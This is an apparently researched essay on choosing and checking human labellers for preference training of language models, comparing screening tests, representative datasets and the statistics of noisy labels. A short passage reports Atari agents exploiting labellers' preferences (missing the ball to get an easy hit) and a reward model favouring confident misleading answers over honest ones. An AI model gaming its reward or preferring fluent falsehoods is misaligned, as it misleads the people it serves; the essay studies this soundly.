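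A team that dismisses people for low agreement has to test them all on the same comparisons, or it may dismiss those who had the hardest ones. Agreement can also fall during a project without anyone becoming careless, because more of the comparisons may be between similar summaries from a good policy as training goes on.

The researchers' own disagreements are a harder problem for the extension model. Working separately, two of them made different choices on about a quarter of the comparisons, so labellers had no single judgement to reproduce on those. Discussion could give labellers a single answer to learn from, since researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but a team can discuss only a small number. On the rest, a labeller's measured agreement depends partly on which researcher checks their work.

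### Labeller drift

The standard that labellers have learned can also change as new people join and experienced ones develop habits. Stiennon and colleagues were concerned that this drift could move labellers away from the researchers' judgement. It could also make comparisons between models unreliable, because labellers might judge models by different criteria in different months.

As a check, the team tracked how often labellers preferred one fixed model's summaries to human-written ones. The share stayed roughly constant, with no more variation than expected from noise.

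This is reassuring only about large shifts. If a batch contained 200 such comparisons, the share would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a change of three or four points would be hard to notice. If some labellers became stricter about accuracy and others more tolerant, the changes could also cancel out in the overall share while agreement between labellers fell. Labellers might also change how they judge a feature that is equally common in both kinds of summary, which would not affect the share.

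The check also cannot distinguish unwanted drift from drift that the researchers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the InstructGPT project as they gave feedback and better understood what they wanted to measure. Labellers who followed those revisions would have changed their criteria, and on the extension model they should have. Researchers therefore have to label new comparisons themselves and see whether labellers still agree with them. Doing this regularly takes a lot of their time, but a fixed set of old answers would preserve a standard that the team may have abandoned.

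### Selecting labellers by test

Training takes time, so developers also try to hire people who already judge as they do. InstructGPT's labellers had to handle a wide range of requests, some offensive or politically sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to select about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI.

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because it was toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had marked the same text and measured agreement.
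- **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that needed careful handling. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked about this ability instead.

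The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final selection by judgement, using anonymised results.

A cut-off of 75% is demanding if the comparisons are as hard as real ones. Researchers on the summarisation project, working separately, agreed on only 73% of one set of comparisons, so a typical member of that team might have failed a test with that cut-off. The InstructGPT test may have used clearer cases, or answers that several researchers had agreed on together.

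Coyne criticises this selection as inconsistent, because the agreement tests favour people who will extend the researchers' judgement, while the work on sensitive speech seems to require independent knowledge of what offends various groups. The objection is only partly convincing. The researchers supplied the answers to the flagging test, so it measured agreement with them, as the ranking test did. The question about cultural groups was meant to find outside knowledge, but Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and Coyne accepts that researchers may want a model that follows other people's standards. The flagging test still conflicts with the question about groups, because a candidate who knew a community well and flagged offensive speech that the researchers had missed would have lost points for the knowledge that the question was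 meant to find.

Meta's process for Llama 2 was more formal, with four tests and published pass marks.

| Test | Content | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| Sensitive topics and ranking | 42 questions, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
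| Judging quality | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 |
| Writing answers | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

In the test on judging quality, candidates had to match team members' answers on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. People agreed far less often on Reddit summaries, so the test questions probably had fairly clear answers. Such a test can identify people who have misunderstood the guidelines, but it is less useful for predicting how they will choose between two good answers, which is where labellers disagree most.

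With only 31 questions, chance also has a large effect on who passes. If the questions are independent, a candidate who would match the team on 80% of such questions in the long run has a 23% chance of passing, and one who would match it on 90% has an 81% chance. Adding tests helps to exclude weak candidates, but it also excludes some good ones.

Some of the people who compared outputs for Llama 2 may not have taken these tests. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers disclose about this kind of training, Chalkidis (2025) links the tests to labellers who wrote example answers and finds it unclear whether the people who supplied preferences also took them. But Meta described the tests as a way of selecting people for its various data collection tasks, and two of the four tests involved ranking answers, so both groups may well have taken them.

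### Unscreened labellers agreed with each other more

One result from InstructGPT does not fit easily with the idea that screening makes labels more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group through the same companies, gave them no screening test and used none of their choices for training. These labellers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labellers.

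The gap of 4.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals, which would make the gap more than four times its standard error. Even if the ± figures were standard errors, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. If the formula's assumptions held, the unscreened group would be right 87% of the time and the screened group 84%.

The two groups may have judged different comparisons. The screened labellers ranked outputs for the training data, and many of these outputs came from similar models. The unscreened group's job was to evaluate finished models, and it is easier to choose between the original GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In the summarisation project, the difficulty of the comparisons alone changed researchers' agreement by 15 points, so a modest difference in difficulty would be enough to explain the gap. The training and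 evaluation instructions also set different priorities.

Screening could also have lowered agreement directly. The researchers selected people who noticed sensitive content and who, between them, knew about many different groups. Such people have more to consider when they compare two answers, and so more to disagree about. Labellers who rely on one simple cue, such as length or confidence, may agree very often. In the 2019 experiment, labellers agreed with each other more than they agreed with researchers.

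If labellers are meant to reproduce the researchers' judgement, the finding does not count directly against the screening, because OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with researchers, whereas the two rates measure only agreement among labellers. To find out whether the screening worked, OpenAI would need researchers to label the same comparisons as both groups. If the unscreened labellers agreed with the researchers as often as the screened ones did, the agreement tests would have achieved little.

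Other results from the project suggest that the choice of labellers mattered little. Unscreened labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as screened labellers did. This is weak evidence, however, because the models differed so much that almost any attentive reader could have seen the improvement. When labellers compared the largest versions directly, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Screened and unscreened labellers would be more likely to differ on closer comparisons.

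Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on data from four of them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out, so most of what the models learned applied to other labellers too. This could be because the labellers had all learned the same standard from the researchers, or because most people like the same kinds of answer. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no group received different instructions.

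### What developers disclose about selection

InstructGPT and Llama 2 are old models, and their developers have since published much less about how they choose labellers. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families from five companies to find out how each developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers. The survey was last updated in September 2025 and includes GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4.

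| Developer | Most detailed account of selection | What its other documents add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT, 2022 | Nothing further from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| Anthropic | A study of its early assistants, 2022 | For Claude 3 and Claude 4, that outside platforms hire and manage the workers |
| Meta | Llama 2, 2023 | Nothing further for Llama 3 or Llama 4 |
| Google | No description of screening or training | For Gemini, that some projects considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity |
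| Alibaba | None | For Qwen 2.5, criteria for labelling but nothing about who applied them |

Even the more detailed accounts are incomplete. Meta reported the pass marks for its Llama 2 labellers but not their number or backgrounds. OpenAI reported both for InstructGPT, although the information on backgrounds came from a voluntary survey that 19 people answered.

Developers now rely less on human labels in some parts of training, which may partly explain why they publish little about how they check labellers. Meta reported that models produced most of the data used to train Llama 3 after the initial stage. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 still describe workers who select preferred outputs, but they don't describe the tests those workers had to pass. Chalkidis also notes that newer technical reports give most of their space to benchmark results and new capabilities. Companies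 may also regard their labelling methods as a commercial advantage.

Lambert's 2026 remark about the lack of open, fully documented preference data suggests that little has changed among open models. Coyne, also writing in 2026, had to rely on papers from 2022 to illustrate how large developers select labellers. Researchers who build public datasets sometimes disclose more. *Cultivating Pluralism*, for example, reports an 85% pass mark on its attention tests, but a labeller could pass those and still disagree with the researchers about which answers were good.

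The missing details matter particularly if developers use labellers to extend their own judgement, because the model's behaviour then depends on what the company's staff consider a good answer. The questions and answers in a screening test are among the most concrete records of the staff's view. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company hired only people who agreed with its staff or anyone who could read carefully and write well.

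## The view that labellers should judge for themselves

Under the extension model, researchers have no reason to change their minds when a labeller disagrees with them. They do have a reason under two other views, which Coyne calls the evidence model and the authority model. Under the evidence model, labellers may notice things that researchers miss, so their choices are evidence about which output is better. Under the authority model, labellers represent the people whom the trained model will affect, so they have some right to decide how it behaves. Labellers use their own judgement under both views, but developers have to recruit different people for each and check their work differently.

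### Labellers as a source of evidence

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to be most valuable for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. If so, long instructions could do harm, because labellers would apply the part of the intuition that researchers could write down and neglect the rest. The team trained early Anthropic assistants to be "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let labellers "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

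Labellers chatted with a model about any task or topic they liked. After each message they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

The researchers first invited workers in the United States who held a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept the people whose writing was varied and sophisticated, because they guessed that these people would also be better at judging responses. They vetted recruits from Upwork in a similar way. This left about 30 regular labellers, roughly half from each site, although the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons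 in a typical week. The researchers banned a few people for very poor work, but they didn't require labellers to match their own choices.

The conjecture that good writers are good judges is doubtful. The team once had labellers review each other's conversations, and considered using how well people reviewed to estimate how well they wrote conversations. Reviewing performance matched writing performance poorly. This result doesn't support the conjecture, but the review scores were too noisy to refute it.

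The researchers left helpfulness fairly open, asking labellers to look for the kind of help that a friend or an expert on the subject would give. They were much firmer about honesty. They told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", warned them that the model invented websites and statistics, and worked through examples. In one, somebody asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and the researchers call an exact figure a terrible response because the model could not have known it. They also posted guidance in a Slack channel every day and discussed difficult cases there. Coyne treats the project as an example of the evidence model but criticises the channel for diluting the labellers' judgement with the researchers' own.

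### Why Anthropic accepted 63% agreement

The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the labellers about 63% of the time. They called this agreement poor compared with that in OpenAI's projects. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.26, about half the 0.54 that Stiennon and colleagues reached on their main set of summaries. If researchers and labellers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about three quarters of the time.

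Bai and colleagues carried on partly because they wanted to find out whether their training methods worked, which did not require settling what "helpful" means. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would be about as useful for the effort involved as a smaller dataset that they had checked more closely.

The usual checks also suited the task badly. On a summarisation project, many people can judge the same pair of summaries, but here each labeller wrote a different conversation. More sophisticated conversations made it harder to choose between the responses. Labellers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, so a cut-off would have removed some of the people the team most wanted to keep. The models also changed almost every week during the last phase, which made the comparisons harder to track over time.

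Part of the disagreement was probably random. The largest reward model, trained on the labellers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did, as would happen if training averaged out individual labellers' mistakes. The researchers also suspected that the 320 comparisons were an unfavourable sample, because the reward model's accuracy in predicting labellers' choices was several percentage points lower on them than on the full test set.

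A separate test, which the team had written earlier, gave better results. It measures whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, using pairs of responses in which one is the intended choice. The reward model chose the intended response 86% of the time, while people tested by another group averaged 75%. So the reward model learned much of what the researchers wanted, even though its training labels matched their choices only 63% of the time.

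However, it failed on honesty. On three pairs, it confidently preferred an impressive but misleading response to an admission of ignorance. One of these misleading responses explained American presidential elections fluently but said there are 270 electors, when there are 538. Researchers wrote the responses by hand, and they were unlike anything in the training data, so the model may not have learned this preference directly from labellers. But Bai and colleagues also found that labellers often chose responses with broken web links, despite the warnings. Even when labellers judge for themselves, their choices can't provide evidence about errors they don't notice.

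The wisdom-of-the-crowd argument is also weaker than it sounds, because only one person judged each comparison and a few dozen people did most of the labelling. The reward model could average over similar comparisons, but if a prolific labeller had unusual taste, there were few other labellers to offset it.

### What each role requires

Coyne divides the evidence model in two, because labellers may supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or evidence about what a community believes or values. Extension and authority bring the total to four cases.

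| Labellers' role | Whom to select | Kind of question to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the researchers' judgement | People likely to choose as the researchers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Researchers' answers, or agreement among labellers | One answer, usually the majority's |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among labellers | One answer, usually the majority's |
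| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | The share of people who choose each answer |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks | A rule that is fair to those who lose, with majority rule as a starting point |

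A labeller asked only whether an output is harmful cannot tell which of these questions to answer. Some will guess what the company wants, others will think of their neighbours, and others will report their own reaction. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain part of the low agreement among labellers in published projects.

A label has authority when it counts because of whom the labeller represents, even if there is no correct answer to find. This differs from evidence, such as a doctor's label on a medical answer, which counts because doctors tend to be right about medicine. Coyne compares a group of representative labellers to a small legislature. He requires that its members be a random or representative selection of the public, and that the developer agree to be bound by their decisions, within limits. A developer that also screens the members for agreement with its own staff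 breaks the first condition, so he considers authority and extension incompatible within one set of labels.

### Labellers as representatives

Advocates of this view point out that there is no typical human labeller. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) argue in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that feedback from a "generic" person comes from somebody with a particular background, and that pooling it anonymously presents that person's values as everyone's. They also see taking part as a matter of justice, which requires developers to ask people for their views and act on what they hear.

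In late 2023, PRISM recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that finds people for research studies. It includes samples from Britain and the United States that roughly match the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about a subject on which people around them disagree.

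Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what makes an answer good. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. An anonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey responses, so anyone who later combines the ratings can see whose views they include.

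People disagreed even when they had asked the same thing. For example, preferences still differed among fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, who asked whether God exists. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation must be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings.

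No model pleased everyone. In the American sample, the most popular one had a 45% chance of receiving the highest rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if ratings were random. This doesn't directly measure disagreement about values, because a person with consistent values may still prefer one model's recipes and another's account of a war.

Researchers at Meta designed a second dataset, Community Alignment, to collect more data from each person and to have many people judge the same outputs. Labellers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four responses to both preset prompts and prompts they wrote themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes a table comparing Community Alignment with the two earlier datasets.

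| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per labeller | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Labellers for each prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Labels traceable to individuals | no | yes | yes |

Before collecting these labels, the Meta team ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, chosen to be nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. For most prompts, the team had prepared three of the responses to differ along one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with individual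 freedom.

People's preferences in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell at the secular and individualist ends. By the researchers' measure, the models' positions matched the preferences of 41% of the people surveyed.

Chance accounts for part of the spread among people, because each participant saw only about seven prompts per scale, if the prompts divided evenly. If people picked at random among the three prepared responses, their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey is still good evidence that many people choose answers the models seldom give, but it is weaker evidence about how much any two people's values differ.

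### One comparison under different roles

An example adapted from the Meta paper, with invented numbers, shows what difference the labellers' role makes. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A says that healing takes time and that friends can help. Response B hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength. Of ten labellers, six prefer A and four prefer B. The researchers prefer A.

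Agreement between labellers and researchers is 60%. Of the 45 possible pairs of labellers, 21 (47%) agree, which is slightly worse than guessing.

If the labellers are there to extend the researchers' judgement, four of them have made a mistake. The researchers would explain to them that the model should not assume a user is religious, then check whether they choose A on similar prompts. If they kept choosing B, the researchers might dismiss them. On this view, the low agreement rate is useful because it shows that the training or the instructions failed.

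If the labellers represent the people who will use the model, nobody has made a mistake and the six-to-four split is a valid finding. It shows that response A, although more popular, would disappoint a large minority. It also suggests that the model might do better to ask whether the user has a faith, or to offer different kinds of comfort to different people. Retraining the four labellers to choose A would remove this information, which is what the researchers wanted to learn.

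The split is informative only if it reflects what people want. If all ten labellers had tossed a coin, they would split six to four or closer about two times in three. Ten labels would also give a standard error of about 15 percentage points if the researchers wanted to estimate how the whole population would divide. The researchers could learn more by looking at other prompts. If the same four people often prefer responses that mention faith, they probably have a real preference, but if the minority contains different people each time, carelessness or indecision is more likely.

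Even a real split can disappear during training. A reward model that learns from all ten labels gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B, since σ(0.41) = 0.6. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either response. A policy that maximises its score minus the penalty then writes them in the ratio

A : B = e^(0.41/β) : 1

With β = 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, which reproduces the vote. With β = 0.1, it writes A about 98% of the time. The minority's labels are still in the dataset, but users would almost never see the response the minority preferred. So researchers who keep disagreement in the data also need a rule for what the model should do with it. Coyne mentions one from 2022 called jury learning, in which a developer states openly which groups should decide a case and in what proportions.

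### What a reward model can recover from the disagreement

If the datasets contain lasting personal preferences, a reward model that knows who is choosing should predict choices better than one that doesn't. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment. Their model scores an output for person u as

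r_u = e · (v + d_u)

Here e is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and output, v is a set of weights shared by everyone, and d_u is that person's adjustment to them. The score is the sum of each number multiplied by its adjusted weight. Setting every d_u to zero leaves a model of what people have in common, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the adjustments contributed.

The personal adjustments didn't measurably improve predictions. On Community Alignment, an existing reward model correctly predicted about 64% of choices not used in training, and the new model about 67%. Removing the adjustments changed the new model's figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The adjustments didn't help on PRISM either. Learning a new person's adjustment from five of their comparisons made predictions worse than using the shared weights.

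A null result could mean that the method is too weak to find personal preferences. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by inventing 60 people with known, often opposed tastes. The method predicted their choices 91% of the time with each person's own weights and 52% with one set of weights for everyone. They also added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, with two groups wanting opposite things, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find strong, simple differences of taste.

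The method may still miss individual preferences that are weaker or that a single set of weights cannot express, and the researchers say they have not shown that individual preferences are absent. They used only English comparisons from 200 people in Community Alignment, which leaves out two thirds of the dataset and probably most of the contrast between countries. PRISM has few comparisons per person. Still, the result is evidence against treating every disagreement in these datasets as a stable difference in values.

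Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting flaw had inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method for learning personal preferences. LoRe's published code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

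### Whom a paid sample represents

Critics of the authority model can point out that a few dozen online workers represent only themselves. This is true of Anthropic's labellers, and Bai and colleagues never claimed otherwise. They wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might build a dataset for this purpose. Under the evidence model, a small group can be enough if its members are good judges of the question.

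The objection is stronger against a project that claims to represent people. PRISM's participants all speak English and do paid tasks online, and they are disproportionately white, Western and educated. The Meta team balanced part of its dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoids calling it representative because, unlike its survey sample, it was not balanced by education or region.

Even so, an imperfect sample can be better than a narrow one. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of their American participants choosing a favourite among the 21 models, then looked at how the wider sample had rated that model. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that other people liked less. The model chosen by 100 men generally suited the whole sample less well than the one chosen by 100 people drawn from that sample.

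In a simulation of choosing between finished models, groups of 100 white participants seemed to make better choices for the average person than representative groups of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. This complicates the case for representative samples, since a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups. The simulation does not show how large these effects would be if the same people supplied training labels.

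Better sampling would still meet only the first of Coyne's conditions. Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment came with a promise from any developer to follow the participants' choices, so for now both datasets record opinions without binding developers to act on them. Kirk and colleagues themselves call this kind of participation "thin", because the people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits it helps create.

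### Who chooses the answers on offer

Labellers can only choose among the outputs that researchers show them. If all four responses to a bereaved user are secular, a labeller who wants a religious one cannot say so, and the label records only which secular response they preferred.

The Meta team found that this happens often. Most projects draw each response independently from a model, which tends to produce variations on one answer. When the researchers drew sets of four responses this way for the 60 survey prompts, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one emphasising security. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help. But when the researchers asked for all four responses at once and told the model to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

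In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labellers with a language model that always chose the response closest to a given value, then used its choices to train other models towards that value. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, training barely changed them. With the deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value better than the original models in 70 to 90% of comparisons. Real labellers are far less consistent than this artificial one, so the gain from their choices would probably be smaller.

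For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore generated three varied responses to each opening prompt and added one ordinary response. This only partly answers the objection, because researchers still decide which kinds of variety to look for, and a model still writes the alternatives, including those meant for people whose views it rarely expresses. All three projects let participants write their own prompts at least some of the time, which gave them control over the subject but not over the answers.

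Coyne replies to the general worry by comparing labellers to an independent public agency. A government sets up the agency and defines its powers, but the agency can make decisions the government dislikes. Similarly, researchers could design the task and then leave the results unchanged. The comparison works only if they do so, and outsiders would need to see the raw labels to check.

### Telling carelessness from disagreement

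When there is no correct answer, it is hard to tell a labeller who clicks at random from one with unusual tastes. Researchers who stop measuring agreement to protect minority views may therefore also let careless work through. This is the most practical of the objections, because Coyne's scheme removes both of the usual checks where labellers have the most freedom.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing attention separately from opinion. They can ask questions whose answers no attentive person would dispute, such as a choice between a relevant response and one about a different subject. The Meta team used attention tests and also had people audit the reasons labellers gave for their choices. A reason such as "it recognised that each child develops at their own pace" shows that the labeller read the response, whether or not the auditor agrees with the choice. The team also paid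 labellers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, whereas most of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk workers paid by the task.

These checks catch labellers who don't read the responses, but not those who read them and choose on a whim. They also return a little authority to the researchers, who have to decide which questions are beyond dispute. That is easy when a response is about the wrong subject, but harder when it makes a false statement about an election, which some labellers may sincerely believe.

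### Different roles for different questions

Coyne recommends that developers collect separate labels for separate qualities instead of one overall judgement. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, and a sample of the community would report what it finds offensive. A representative group would decide political questions on which reasonable people disagree. The company would set the model's tone, in which it has a legitimate interest. Low agreement would then suggest a problem with the factual labels but would be normal for the political ones.

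This would cost more, and it doesn't settle how much each quality should count when they conflict. Many comparisons also fit several categories at once. For example, whether to mention faith to a grieving stranger depends partly on tone, what people find presumptuous, and whose view of comfort the model should adopt. Someone has to classify the question before any labeller sees it, and the researchers will do this unless the developer assigns that job to others too.

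## Does higher agreement give a better reward model?

Developers screen labellers, take majority votes and delete doubtful labels partly because they expect cleaner labels to train a better reward model. The result depends on why labellers disagreed, because collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not a preference labellers share. Raising agreement can therefore improve the reward model, waste money or make the model worse, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

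### What random mistakes do to the scores

Suppose that labellers who read carefully would prefer output A to output B with probability p, and that misclicks and tired reading then flip a share e of all labels. A recorded label favours A if the labeller preferred A and nothing went wrong, or if the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

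Measured from an even split, this is p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but they never push it past 50% as long as e is below one half. The output that most careful labellers prefer still wins most of the recorded labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the numbers look like this:

| Careful labellers who prefer A | Recorded labels for A | True score gap | Learned score gap |
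|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The order stays the same, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. Smaller gaps also give the penalty in the policy's training more weight, so the policy stays closer to the original model. Researchers can weaken the penalty to compensate, but this doesn't restore the gaps' relative sizes.

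They can also build the flips into the reward model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which makes e = 0.05 in this formula because a random answer is wrong half the time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the corrected prediction as 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the prediction before any mistakes. If the assumed error rate is right, the model can fit the noisy labels and still learn the true gaps.

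Random mistakes also increase the number of labels needed. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the signal in each label for a close comparison is multiplied by 1 − 2e while the noise stays about the same, so the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e)². That is about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped, 2.8 times as many at 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Why a consistent preference does not average out

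The formula assumed that every comparison has the same chance of a flip. But two groups of labellers could both match the researchers' standard on 80% of comparisons and make different kinds of mistakes. In one group, each labeller makes mistakes at random on a fifth of comparisons. In the other, the labellers apply the standard perfectly except on the same fifth of comparisons, where they all prefer the wrong output for the same reason.

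| | Random mistakes | Shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Match the researchers' standard | 80% | 80% |
| Agree with one another | 68% | 100% |
| Best possible reward model, with unlimited labels | 100% | 80% |

The labellers who never disagree with one another produce the worse reward model. In the formula, e is zero on most comparisons and one on the rest, where the order reverses because e exceeds one half.

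When most labellers disagree with the researchers, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. If 60% of labellers prefer B where the researchers want A, the standard error of that estimated share is 4.9 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. As labels are added, the estimate settles at 60%, and the reward model becomes more likely to score B above A.

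### Labels from a program that makes no mistakes

Video games allow a fairly direct test, because a program can always pick the clip that earned more points. Researchers can then compare its labels with those of paid labellers, and judge the trained player by the game score.

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human labels each and compared them with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a program that labelled perfectly. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 of the program's. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of perfect labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer perfect labels. The researchers ran each human experiment only once, so individual results could be due to luck.

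Ibarz and colleagues later used nine Atari games and up to 6,800 labels, and their agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. They found that 5% to 10% of the human labels were mistakes. By the formula, this makes each label worth 19% to 36% less than a perfect one, which is not far from the 40% discount in the earlier project. When they added mistakes to the program's labels, error rates like those of their labellers did little harm in most games but serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

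Consistent differences between the labellers' preferences and the game score did more damage. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which did not lower the real score, and the agent became passive. Of the nine games, these three were the only ones in which human labels did clearly worse than perfect labels.

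Labels that consistently differ from the task's reward can also help. Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and the resulting robot outperformed those trained on perfect labels. In the driving game Enduro, an agent scores only by overtaking cars, but labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The agent trained on their labels learned faster than one trained on the score. A filter that deleted every label at odds with the score would have removed this useful guidance on how to play.

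### Discarding doubtful labels

Stiennon and colleagues had to judge their filters by how well the resulting reward models predicted people's choices, because no program can measure the true quality of a summary. Leaving out labels that fell below each labeller's confidence threshold made the reward model worse, even though these labels were less useful than confident ones. Leaving out workers who agreed less often with the researchers also didn't help. The paper reports no accuracy figures for either filter.

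By a rough calculation, a mediocre label can be worth keeping. If a labeller gets a share a of comparisons right, their accuracy above chance is s = 2a − 1. The information in N labels of this accuracy about a close comparison is roughly proportional to N × s². Adding a few labels from a less accurate person therefore increases the total information if that person's s is more than half the average.

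If most labellers are right 83% of the time, s is 0.66, and anyone who is right more than 67% of the time improves the data. The summarisation team had already screened its recruits and dismissed the worst performers, so probably few of the remaining labellers were below 67%.

By this calculation, adding 100 random labels to every 1,000 good ones does about as much harm as losing 91 of the good ones. Screening out people who click at random is therefore worthwhile, but also removing those who are merely below average probably isn't.

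The team measured a reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted labels from the same pool of labellers as its training labels. If those labellers shared a preference that the researchers did not want, a reward model that learned it would score higher. The experiments therefore support tolerating random mistakes, but they can't show whether filtering would have reduced a systematic difference between labellers and researchers.

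### One label on three comparisons, or three labels on one

In the same project, the majority of three labels matched the researchers more often than a single label did. The team still usually bought one label per comparison, because it wanted to cover as many comparisons as possible. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the choice looks like this:

| | 3,000 single labels | 1,000 majority votes |
|---|---|---|
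| Different comparisons | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Agreement with researchers | 72% | 77% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Comparisons × corrected agreement² | 581 | 292 |

The last row measures relative information, and the single labels carry about twice as much as the votes. The researchers' own mistakes also affect corrected agreement, but they reduce both columns by the same factor and cancel in the comparison. The single labels also cover three times as many summaries, so the reward model's training data include more of the ways a summary can be good or bad.

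Majority voting would give less information for the money than single labels even if labellers' mistakes were fully independent. If a single label has above-chance accuracy s, a majority of three has (3s − s³)/2, which is at most 1.5 times as high. Squaring this ratio gives at most 2.25 times the information for three times the money. Voting loses information because it records a 2–1 split and a 3–0 split as the same answer. A team that has already paid for three labels per comparison should usually train on all three rather than on the majority.

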